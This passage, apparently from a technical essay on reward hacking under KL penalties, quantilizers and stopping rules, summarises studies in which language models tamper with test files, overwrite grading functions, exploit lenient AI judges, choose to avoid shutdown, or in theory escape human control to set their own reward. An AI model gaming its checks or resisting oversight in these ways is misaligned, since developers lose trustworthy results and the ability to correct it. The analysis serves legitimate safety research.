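Exploits overtake genuine solutions when the coefficient β falls below b/ln(p/e). With b = 0.5, that threshold is 0.22 for the weaker assistant and 0.08 for the stronger one, so β can be smaller with the stronger assistant before exploits take over. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of threshold in a simplified model where the base model rarely produces bad outputs and the scorer overrates them. The rarer the bad outputs, the better the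 scorer looks on a sample from the base model. In the paper's experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the scorer with expert labels on base-model outputs did not stop the reward hacking, but labelling outputs chosen to cover the policies that training might produce helped.

The stronger assistant's advantage also depends on its exploits earning no more than the weaker one's. Multiplying p by 50 divides the odds of exploitation by 50, but raising the exploit bonus by β ln 50 cancels that reduction. The required increase is 0.98 at β = 0.25, about as much as a genuine solution earns, but only 0.20 at β = 0.05.

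Capping the reward at the score of a genuine solution removes the bonus, so the share of exploits returns to e/(e + p). *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but improved the model's win rate, and that lowering the reward ceiling had a similar effect.

A fixed coefficient β can still push a stronger base model further than the developer needs. Dymetman calculates that making 90% of responses pass takes a β of 0.23 for a base model that starts at 10% and 0.45 for one that starts at 50%. A model that already passes 90% of the time needs no training, which corresponds to an infinite β. If the developer keeps β at 0.23 for the stronger models, training amplifies any exploit that earns a bonus more than is necessary to reach 90%.

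All this assumes that the penalty works as written. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* shows that some common implementations don't impose it properly. One, on average, doesn't pull the policy towards the reference. Another converges to a different policy from the exponentially reweighted one.

### Rewards that vary continuously

When a proxy reward is finely graded, as many are, there is no sharp line between good responses and exploits. Suppose the true reward of the base model's responses is normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the scorer adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

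Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(R/β) moves its average by its variance divided by β and leaves its spread alone. Training therefore raises the average true reward by s²/β and the average error by 1/β. It costs (s² + 1)/(2β²) nats. Put in terms of a budget of K nats, the proxy reward rises by

√( 2(s² + 1)K ).

Mroueh proves that this formula is an upper limit when the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that it is exact for a normal distribution. A share s²/(s² + 1) of the rise is real improvement and the rest is error. Gao and colleagues describe the same division, with optimization split between quality and noise in proportion to their variances.

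A stronger base model can have a smaller s, because its responses differ less in quality when nearly all of them are good. The table below compares the two budgets with s halved. They give identical results at s = 1.

| | s = 1, either budget | s = 0.5, cap of 2 nats | s = 0.5, coefficient of 0.707 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nats spent | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Gain in true reward | 1.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
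| Proxy gap | 1.41 | 1.79 | 1.41 |

Under the cap, training still uses 2 nats, but quality varies less, so training selects more for errors and the proxy gap rises from 1.41 to 1.79. Under the coefficient, the gap is 1/β for any s, and training leaves unused any nats that would add more penalty than proxy reward.

The stronger model may have started with a much higher true reward, so it can still end up ahead despite its smaller gain. The increase in the gap is also limited, because the gap under the cap would be 2.00 even if the responses did not differ in quality. Gao and colleagues measured nearly the same gap for the two policy sizes they compared, so the effect may be small in practice.

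A stronger model does not necessarily have a smaller s, either. If the true reward is 1 for working software and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the base model produces working software. This rises from 0.10 at p = 1% to 0.50 at p = 50% and falls back to 0.25 only at about p = 93%. While p is below 50%, a better base model produces outputs that vary more in true quality, so selection can gain more, which supports the optimistic argument even under a cap.

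The result also changes if a stronger model produces a wider range of errors. If s stays at 0.5 and the standard deviation of the error rises from 1 to 1.5, the gap becomes 2.85 under the cap and 3.18 under the coefficient, where the budget used rises to 2.5 nats. A coefficient lets training move further whenever there is more proxy reward to gain, even if the gain comes from errors. In this model, a fixed coefficient keeps the gap from growing only if the spread of errors doesn't grow.

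### What makes true reward fall

In the normal model, further optimization always raises the true reward, though by less than it raises the proxy reward. The model must be incomplete, because Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise and then fall.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove an identity that helps locate the turning point. The change in true reward equals the covariance, across the base model's responses, between the true reward and the factor by which training multiplies each response's probability. The identity also applies to a further small training step from a partly trained policy. That step raises the true reward if the better of the policy's current responses still tend to score higher, and lowers it if they tend to score lower.

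True reward can fall if the scorer's errors favour bad responses. In the normal model with an error spread of 1, it falls from the first step if the correlation between error and true reward is below −s, where s is the spread of true reward across the base model's responses. No correlation is low enough when s is 1, but any correlation below −0.5 is enough when s is 0.5. A base model whose responses vary little in quality is therefore easier to make worse.

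Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that true reward grows without limit as the coefficient shrinks if errors are independent of true reward, extreme errors are rare enough, and true reward has no upper bound. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than under a normal distribution, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL divergence while their true reward is no better than the base model's. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but occasionally gives a response with an enormous proxy reward.

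*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that limiting a different measure of distance, the Rényi divergence, prevents this for a certain class of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which appeared to have light tails. They suspect that the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from errors that were not independent of true reward.

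In the coding assistant example, a single type of exploit can make the true reward rise and then fall. Suppose a failed attempt earns 0 and a genuine solution earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while tampering with the tests earns 1.5 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. The stronger assistant starts with 50% genuine solutions and 0.1% tampering. As the coefficient shrinks, its share of genuine solutions climbs to 97% at 0.66 nats, then drops to 77% at 1.58 nats and 22% at 5 nats. Training at first mostly replaces failures with genuine solutions, but once few failures are left, it replaces genuine solutions with tampering.

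The peak comes when the average proxy reward reaches 1, the score of a genuine solution. In this example, the covariance between true and proxy reward is the share of genuine solutions times (1 − the average proxy reward), so it changes sign at that point.

### Stopping at a target score

A developer can also train the policy to reach a target proxy reward while staying as close as possible to the reference. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of this rule, called Constrained PPO, that Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023. To choose the target, the developer first trains several policies without a KL penalty and compares their proxy scores with those of a more trusted "gold" model. The developer then picks a cautious target, below the level where the two scores begin to diverge.

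Under this rule, there is no leftover budget to spend. A stronger base model starts closer to the target and stops sooner.

The next table shows the results of all three rules for the coding assistant, with tampering still earning 1.5. Each cell gives the share of attempts that are genuine solutions, then the share that are tampering. The remaining attempts fail. The figures are for ideal training, which follows the exponential formula exactly.

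| Rule | p = 0.01, e = 0.001 | p = 0.5, e = 0.001 | p = 0.5, e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 5 nats | 29%, 65% | 22%, 78% | 0%, 100% |
| Coefficient of 0.25 | 28%, 21% | 97%, 1.4% | 57%, 42% |
| Stop at an average proxy reward of 1 | 35%, 44% | 97%, 1.9% | 72%, 19% |

Under the cap, the stronger assistant ends up with fewer genuine solutions than the weaker one, even though it started with 50 times as many. This illustrates the opposing argument, and it happens even if the exploit is no likelier than before. Under the other two rules, the same improvement in the base model produces a large gain. If the exploit rate also rises to 5%, much of that gain disappears, and the cap no longer prevents complete exploitation, which takes only 3.00 nats.

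The stopping rule uses 3.55 nats on the weaker assistant and 0.66 on the stronger one. These are also the best caps for the two models, so a developer who kept a cap would have to cut it by about four fifths for the stronger model to get the same benefit.

Real training usually falls short of these ideal policies. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests on safety and summarization, three common training methods earned much less reward than the theoretical maximum at the same KL divergence, while best-of-n sampling came close to it. Better training methods would use more of the leftover nats to increase proxy reward, including through exploits.

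The stopping rule does well here because the target is the score that honest work receives. An average score of 1.2 requires tampering in at least 40% of responses, whichever base model the developer starts from. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a developer can stop training before true reward begins to fall, given a limit on how far the proxy reward differs from the true reward. It also notes that stopping early may give up true reward that further training would gain.

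A policy can also reach a reasonable target without getting better at its task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a defect-identification system whose explanations were graded by an AI judge. A prompt change that adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the precision of the system's defect identification stayed the same. A rule that stopped optimization at an 80% pass rate would have accepted the new prompt.

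The target also has to be an absolute score. Suppose that in the normal model the developer requires the same improvement over each base model, 2.83 points of proxy reward. With s = 1 the gap is 1.41, as before. With s = 0.5, training uses 3.2 nats and the gap grows to 2.26. If the target is an absolute score, the model with s = 0.5 needs a smaller improvement, but it has to start at least 1.06 points higher to keep the gap at 1.41 or below. Those points must also reflect better work, because a base model that starts higher by exploiting the scorer will also stop sooner, with its exploits still in place.

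## How far a budget can raise the odds of a rare exploit

The optimistic argument's third premise compares p, the probability that the base model behaves well, with e, its base exploit rate. When an exploit scores higher than honest work, training can raise the exploit's probability well above e. The size of the increase depends on the kind of budget.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

A quantilizer makes each response in the top-scoring fraction q of its reference distribution 1/q times as likely, apart from any response that straddles the cutoff, which gets a smaller multiple. It discards the rest. So for every response y,

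Q(y) ≤ π₀(y)/q,

where Q is the quantilizer's distribution. Summing over all responses that count as exploits gives the first part of Taylor's result: exploits with a total reference probability of e get a probability of at most e/q. For the second part, let h(y) be the harm that response y does, with h(y) ≥ 0. Then

Σ Q(y)h(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(y)h(y),

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference. If a coding assistant's reference model destroys a user's data once in 10,000 tasks, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most once in 1,000, however badly the proxy reward misjudges data loss.

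Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among rules with this guarantee. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the theorem and proves a slightly more general version. If a developer wants expected harm to stay within 1/q times the reference's for every possible harm function, no response may become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference, because a harm function could put all the harm on that response. A quantilizer gets the most proxy reward within this limit by raising the best-scoring responses to their maximum probability, one after another, until the probabilities add up to one.

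The guarantee has a condition that is easy to miss. Carey splits the true reward into the proxy reward and a hidden part that the proxy leaves out. The hidden part can be arbitrarily bad for some responses, as long as its average under the reference is at least −k. But there must also be a limit c on how good it can be. The quantilizer's average hidden reward is then at least

−(k + (1 − q)c)/q.

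Without such a limit, there is no guarantee. A few responses with enormous unscored benefits could offset terrible ones in the reference's average, and the quantilizer might discard the good ones and keep the terrible ones.

Repeated choices also weaken the limit on risk, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an agent destroys a company's records only if it deletes the backup, skips a check and overwrites the original, and the reference model does each of these independently 1% of the time. The reference model then destroys the records once in a million tasks. If the agent quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1, each step can happen up to 10% of the time, and the agent can destroy the records as often as once in a thousand tasks. Quantilizing can therefore multiply the odds by up to 1/q for one choice and up to (1/q)³ for three.

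Quantilizing over whole plans brings the multiplier back to 1/q, but the agent then has to commit to a plan in advance. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequential decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, under the assumption that costs are independent. The records example violates that kind of assumption because no single step does the damage.

### The same exploit under a KL cap

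Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay low while one response's probability ratio becomes enormous. Suppose training raises the probability of exploits from e to x and scales down everything else evenly. When e is small, the divergence is close to x ln(1/e) − H(x), where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) and never exceeds 0.69. Under a cap of K nats, the highest possible exploit rate therefore satisfies

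x ≈ (K + H(x)) / ln(1/e).

The table compares this ceiling with that of a quantilizer whose divergence has the same upper limit, which means setting q = exp(−K).

| Base exploit rate | Cap of 1 nat | Quantilizer, q = 0.37 | Cap of 5 nats | Quantilizer, q = 0.0067 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 9.5% | 0.0003% | 41% | 0.015% |
| one in ten thousand | 16% | 0.03% | 62% | 1.5% |
| one in a hundred | 36% | 2.7% | 100% | 100% |

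If a stronger base model raises the exploit's rate from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the quantilizer's ceiling also rises a hundredfold, but only to 1.5%. Under a cap of 5 nats, the ceiling was already unacceptable and rises by half. Making exploits rarer hardly helps under the cap, because the ceiling depends only on the logarithm of the base rate. An exploit with a base rate of one in a trillion could still reach 20%.

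The third premise therefore protects strongly under a quantilizer but weakly under a KL cap. Best-of-n sampling is like the quantilizer here, because it makes no response more than n times as likely. With n = 402, for which the standard formula gives a KL divergence of 5 nats, the probabilities of the two rarer exploits rise to at most 0.04% and 3.9%.

These are ceilings for ideal optimization. Reinforcement learning may fall short of them because it can only reinforce an exploit that turns up in its samples. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using other language models as judges and no KL penalty. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". The untrained policy gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses. When training started from a policy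 that had not been taught them, 300 steps led to no exploitation.

Lyu and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy to give 14 kinds of worthless answer at various rates. For each kind they calculated its exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded responses per training step. They multiplied the kind's starting rate by the share of such answers that the judge accepts and by the 256 responses in a step. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the kind with the highest exposure. Ranking the kinds by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first one exploited in only 6 of those runs. The number of steps before exploitation took hold was roughly inversely proportional to the exposure.

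The base exploit rate thus affects whether training discovers an exploit much more than it affects how much exploitation the KL cap allows. A run of 300 steps draws 76,800 responses. On average, these include 0.08 instances of a one-in-a-million exploit, 8 of a one-in-ten-thousand exploit and 768 of a one-in-a-hundred exploit. In the experiment, exploitation set in after 234 to 804 rewarded responses of the relevant kind. If a stronger base model tries an exploit a hundred times as often, training could discover it early instead of never, even though the KL cap would have allowed frequent exploitation in either case. Rarity gives less protection in longer training runs.

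Starting rates also don't determine which exploit ends up dominant. In several runs, a kind of answer with lower exposure later replaced the one that dominated first, because the judge accepted it more often.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The calculation so far uses a fixed reward for an exploit. But the reward may have no practical upper limit, in which case the tail of the scorer's errors matters. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

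To show that a policy can exploit such errors at almost no KL divergence, Kwa and colleagues move probability onto errors above a high threshold t until about 1/t of all responses have one. Each of those errors is at least t, so the average error rises by about 1 or more whatever the threshold. The cost in nats is roughly

(1/t) · ln(1/P(error > t)).

Suppose P(error > t) is 1/t³. Raising it to 1/t uses 0.08 nats of the budget at t = 100 and 0.013 at t = 1,000, and the amount keeps falling towards zero as t grows. If P(error > t) is instead exp(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, the same change uses 0.94 nats at t = 100 and approaches 1 nat at higher thresholds, so aiming for bigger errors doesn't use less of the budget. To raise the average error by more than 1, the policy can shift more probability to errors above t, using a larger multiple of 1/t.

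A KL cap is a poor defence against rare exploits. Kwa and colleagues think that true reward under a cap will probably end up close to the base model's. They argue informally that a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the scorer and how extreme the exploits are. More extreme exploits are rarer under the reference model, so to use them without exceeding the cap, the policy has to give up some quality or exploit less often. Once exploits supply most of the proxy reward, giving up quality loses less of that reward than exploiting less often.

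With a fixed q, a quantilizer makes extreme errors at most 1/q times as likely as they are under the base model. But lowering q to get better responses can eventually stop working. A quantilizer keeps only responses above a proxy-score threshold, a method Kwa and colleagues also study, and lowering q raises that threshold. If errors are independent of true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the remaining responses approaches the base model's average as the threshold rises, because the responses are selected almost entirely for their errors.

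A better base model could change this only by changing how quickly large errors become rare. Making them all a hundred times rarer isn't enough. In the 1/t³ example, that raises the budget needed at t = 1,000 from 0.013 to 0.017 nats, but aiming for errors above 10,000 instead lowers it to 0.002 nats. To make the tail light, the model would have to make larger errors exponentially rarer than smaller ones. A stronger model could also make a light tail heavy, if it produced extreme responses that a weaker one would essentially never write.

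In real reward models, the tail of the scores depends on where the responses come from. For Starling 7B-alpha, one of the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, scores looked roughly normal on responses sampled from a Llama chat model, but the evidence was ambiguous on random strings of tokens. They also searched directly for strings that Starling scores highly. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its responses would be 13.35 nats from the Llama model, because that model gives the string a vanishingly small probability, and would gain only about 0.02 in average reward. For a policy to use the string that often and be only 0.1 nats from its base model, the base model would have to write it about once in every few million responses.

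The problem cannot arise when the reward is bounded, as it is with a pass/fail test suite. But bounding the reward has a drawback when the true reward is unbounded. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to consider huge gains or losses if its rewards were clipped.

### Jermyn's argument about power and danger

The quantilizer's guarantee limits the probability of good outcomes as well as bad ones. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn argues that this makes the method less useful than it looks. A language model asked for one response in the style of a good person is very unlikely to take over the world, and equally unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. If each outcome has a probability of one in a billion under the reference distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise each to at most one in ten million.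 Lowering q raises both limits by the same factor, so the system becomes more powerful and more dangerous at the same rate.

Selecting responses this way also takes a lot of compute. Returning one from the top fraction q requires about 1/q samples, so ten bits of optimization (a thousandfold selection) requires about a thousand samples. Jermyn suspects that developers who want more capability will do better to train bigger models for longer.

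The argument holds the reference model fixed, so switching to a stronger one changes the trade-off. Suppose the proxy reward ranks all good responses at the top. If 1% of the base model's responses are good (p = 0.01), a developer has to sample from the top 1% (q = 0.01) to get only good responses, which allows exploits at up to 100 times their base rate. With p = 0.5, q = 0.5 is enough and the multiplier is 2. At equal quality, the stronger model is therefore safer unless its base exploit rate is more than 50 times as high. If the developer keeps q at 0.01, the multiplier stays at 100 and applies to a model that may be able to do more harm.

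One commenter replies that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems not built on a generative model, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. They were never meant to make generative models safer. The commenter considers the statistical trade-off fairly unimportant and worries more that the training distribution may not be safe.

Carey's experiments are consistent with both sides. They used three simulated tasks (a car on a hill, a hopping robot and video pinball) with deliberately wrong proxy rewards. Quantilizers built from human demonstrations got a better true score than reinforcement learning on all three. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation of the same demonstrations on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Only pinball met the conditions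 of the guarantee.

Another commenter objects that the guarantee needs an upper bound on how much the proxy reward overstates each action's value. Jermyn agrees and doubts that useful bounds exist. Carey's version of the theorem shows that a weaker condition is enough. The proxy may overstate a single action's value by any amount, provided the average overstatement under the reference is limited and the proxy doesn't understate any action's value by much. That average may still be hard to bound, because rare disasters can dominate it. Ten thousand harmless samples provide very little evidence about a one-in-a-billion catastrophe, and even a good imitator of trusted people may be unable to rule one out.

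### How pretraining changes the base exploit rate

Base exploit rates depend partly on the text about AI in a model's training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI systems. They gave each base model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or making a successor loyal to the model's own goals.

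| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Most of the benefit came from documents added in roughly the last tenth of base-model training, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model. The differences partly persisted after post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with added aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the model trained with added misaligned examples also did better than the ordinary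 one after post-training.

This shows that two base models of the same size can differ fivefold in how often they favour bad behaviour. But choosing between two written options is not the same as exploiting a reward, and the post-training did not include reinforcement learning against a test suite or similar scorer.

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic measured something closer to the base exploit rate. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued the pretraining of several models on one of two sets of synthetic documents. The first set described Anthropic's AI, Claude, as always exploiting its rewards, and the second described it as never doing so. Neither set contained demonstrations. In the largest model of the main series, the rate of reward hacking on leading requests rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set and fell to 3.5%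 with the second. In a separate model, Haiku, the rate went from 4.1% to 7.2% and 2.9%, respectively.

Hu and colleagues also tested a rarer and more blatant exploit, overwriting the function that tests the model's code. The prompt included the grading code, with comments describing the vulnerability. After light training on answer formats, the ordinary Haiku model attempted the exploit in 0.02% of cases, and the models trained on the two sets of documents attempted it in 0.09% and 0.01%. Under a cap of 5 nats, the exploit rate could rise from 0.02% to at most 66%, or from 0.09% to at most 79%. With a quantilizer at q = exp(−5), those limits would be 3% and 13%.

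More realistic post-training reduced the overwriting rate to zero or nearly zero, but the models may still differ even when the rate is that low. In a further test, Hu and colleagues trained the models on helpful examples, and all of them then rarely reasoned about maximizing reward. Next, they applied reinforcement learning with a grader that also accepted exploits. Reward hacking increased in every model, and those that had read the documents about a reward-hacking Claude reasoned about maximizing reward much more often.

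The light fine-tuning that often produces the reference policy provides a stronger example. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the file that checks the answer, so a model could solve the puzzle or tamper with the files. Only two of eight instruction-tuned models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning began without further fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. These were all the solutions that passed the check, and about 1.2% of them were exploits.

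After this fine-tuning, the models still cheated at a rate close to zero. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning they began to exploit the check, and two of them, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, eventually cheated more than 96% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all. In a separate comparison that held dataset size fixed, a higher share of exploits in the fine-tuning data made cheating start earlier.

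Model families also differ in how readily they learn exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes tests with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen models were very slow to learn to exploit rewards unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. After fine-tuning on some exploits, GPT-OSS models picked up others much more readily.

### Missing measurements

Testing the third premise requires measuring p and e on the same tasks, for base models of several sizes from one family, before any training on rewards. None of these experiments did this. Tice and colleagues used a single size. Hu and colleagues compared sizes, but their main measure used criteria loose enough that an honest response can also meet them, such as whether a review exaggerates a phone's features.

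Published exploit rates don't show how a base model's size affects its exploit rate before reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) declines to infer any general effect of scale from them, because the rates don't separate the effect of a model's size from the effects of its training, prompts, architecture and tasks. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the reward 0.6% of the time and a version trained further by reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports rates of 8% for a 1.5B model and 45–50% for 7–8B models, but it measured them after reinforcement learning had amplified whatever tendency to exploit the models started with.

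A developer can easily measure e directly for common exploits, but rare ones require many samples. If a developer samples n independent responses and finds no exploits, the 95% upper confidence limit on e is about 3/n. Showing that e is below one in a million therefore takes about three million responses with no exploits.

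## Whether a better imitator of trusted people allows a larger budget

The fourth premise of the optimistic argument is that the base model is a trustworthy reference. One defence of this premise is that base models imitate people. If careful programmers never tamper with a test suite, a good imitation of them should hardly ever do so, and a policy close to the imitation should be safe. On this view, a stronger base model should allow a larger budget because it imitates people more accurately.

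Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this defence fails. They distinguish the trusted people, whose behaviour supplies the training data, from the model that imitates them. "Trusted" here means only that these people never cause the particular outcomes the developer wants to prevent. Many people whose writing is in real pretraining data don't meet even that standard, so the argument assumes better training data than developers actually have.

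### People and their imitator

Suppose trusted people always place a coin tails up, and a model trained on their behaviour gives heads a probability of 1%. The model is a very good imitation by the measure its training minimizes, KL(people ‖ model), which is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the model has zero divergence from it and so meets any budget. But the policy places the coin heads up 1% of the time, which the people never do, so its divergence from them, KL(policy ‖ people), is infinite.

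The problem lies in the direction of the divergence. Training on people's behaviour heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something people do, but barely penalizes it for giving a little probability to something they never do. Write π for the trained policy, π₀ for the imitator and τ for the trusted people. Then

KL(π ‖ τ) = KL(π ‖ π₀) + Σ π(y) · ln( π₀(y)/τ(y) ).

A budget limits only the first term on the right. The sum after it measures how much more likely the imitator is than the people to give a response, averaged over the trained policy's responses. Optimization can make this sum large by favouring high-scoring responses that the imitator is more likely to give than the people are.

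A developer could instead train the imitator to minimize KL(model ‖ people). Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, prove guarantees for a student model that imitates a teacher by minimizing the divergence in this direction. But this requires the teacher's action probabilities, which a language model can provide and a person can't. The guarantees also assume that every candidate student has a finite divergence from the teacher, which rules out the coin example.

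More data helps in familiar situations. If people have placed the coin tails up n times and never heads up, a standard Bayesian estimate gives heads a probability of 1/(n + 2) the next time. Making heads certain then takes 9.2 nats after 10,000 observations and 13.8 after a million, so a hundredfold increase in data adds 4.6 nats. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about situations with no such record.

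### Why an imitator leaves room for simple behaviour

The theorem uses an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a formal model of prediction that no computer can run exactly. The imitator's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of every program that could have produced the people's actions. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs start with more weight. Each weight then rises or falls according to how well the program predicted what the people did.

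Suppose a coding agent works through one long history and something unprecedented happens, such as the first request in a newly invented programming language. The proof shows what the imitator must predict at that point.

1. Take any program that predicts the people's actions. Write a switching version of it that behaves identically until the unprecedented event. After the event, the switching version searches for a policy with nearly the highest expected reward and follows it.

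2. The switching version is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe the event, the goal and a target level of reward, and add a fixed amount of code for the search. The switching version's starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.

3. Before the event, both versions make the same predictions, so no training data can favour one over the other. The ratio of their weights is still at least 2^(−Δ) when the event happens.

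4. The same is true of every program the imitator considers, so the switching versions together hold more than 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. After the event, the imitator must give any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

5. No sequence of actions is then more than 2^Δ times as likely under the reward-seeking policy as under the imitator. The divergence between them is less than Δ ln 2, or 0.69 nats per bit.

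Written out, the limit is

KL(π ‖ π₀) < ( K(goal) + K(event) + K(target) + d ) · ln 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something and d is a constant. (The printed theorem divides by log 2, which gives a looser but still valid limit.) The target term describes the required reward multiplied by the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. Its length is hard to interpret, but choosing a target that makes the product a simple number keeps it short, possibly at the expense of some reward.

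The formula includes neither the trusted people's standards of behaviour nor the amount of training data. A goal such as "maximize the sum of rewards" has a very short description. The agent can also save its whole budget for a suitable event, because copying the imitator uses none of it.

The theorem shows that nearly the highest reward is available within a modest budget. This leads to harm only if the policies that earn such high rewards behave badly. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent in the real world that can secure the highest reward permanently only by escaping human control and setting its own reward. A coding agent that could overwrite its own pass rate would be a small-scale example. If honest work already earns the maximum reward, as it can with a pass/fail test, the reward-seeking policy may be harmless.

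A situation can be too new to predict how people would behave but still familiar enough to predict what earns reward, because rewards often carry over to new situations more easily than behaviour does. In a new programming language, for example, a passing test is still recognizable, even though nobody has yet seen how careful programmers write in that language.

The theorem's budget covers an agent's whole lifetime, so a small allowance per action can add up to a large total. A budget of 5 nats corresponds to about 7 bits, far too few to describe a search procedure, so the theorem has little bearing on a budget of that size. But an agent allowed 0.01 nats per action over a million actions has a total of 10,000 nats, or about 14,400 bits. That is 1.8 kilobytes of program, which may be plenty for a search procedure.

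An imitator sampled in the ordinary way would very rarely follow the reward-seeking policy. The danger comes from an optimizer that searches for that policy, not from imitation itself. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) disputes six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction.

### How slowly the safe budget grows

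Any budget above Δ ln 2 permits nearly the highest reward, so the simplest unprecedented event still to come limits how large a safe budget can be. More training data can raise this limit, because events that have already happened can no longer serve as the trigger. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event in the last month of someone's life with the simplest one in their second month.

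Their Proposition 2 shows that the ceiling rises very slowly. The complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data.

The proof uses the fact that reaching time step T is always a new event. Describing that event takes about as many bits as describing the number T, and some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a hundred, have very short descriptions. However much data the imitator has seen, there is always a later time step whose number has a short description.

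No real agent will reach step 10¹⁰⁰, so the proposition on its own is weaker than it sounds, but a similar argument works for shorter lifetimes. An agent that doubles the length of its existing record passes a step whose number is a power of two, 2ⁿ, and describing that step mainly requires describing n. Increasing the record from a trillion steps (about 2⁴⁰) to a trillion trillion (about 2⁸⁰) doubles n, which adds about one bit to the description and 0.69 nats to the ceiling. Other events can be even simpler to describe, and Cohen and colleagues point out that self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

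For an ideal imitator, then, better imitation barely raises the ceiling on safe budgets. It doesn't lower the ceiling either, so the theorem gives no reason to think a fixed budget becomes riskier because the imitator has improved. The risk grows with the strength of the optimizer, since a weak one may never find the reward-seeking policy that the budget allows. A budget below the ceiling may still be unsafe, because the theorem only identifies budgets that are too large.

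Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence can make matters worse. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved, regardless of where it went. With a limit of 0.1, training can move ten percentage points of probability to the highest-scoring action, even if the reference policy never takes it. A finite limit on KL divergence rules out any action the reference policy never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even when the reference is the trusted people themselves.

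### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model that was close to the state of the art when they chose it. They set up conversations between a teacher and a student. The unmodified model generated the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. The same model with a small trained layer on top generated the teacher's lines. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

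The experimenters first tried a fixed per-token penalty on KL divergence. Once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy, the reward far exceeded the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. They therefore built a policy with a hard limit on the total divergence over a conversation, with each token using up part of that limit. During training they slowly raised the limit from zero to 10 or 20 nats.

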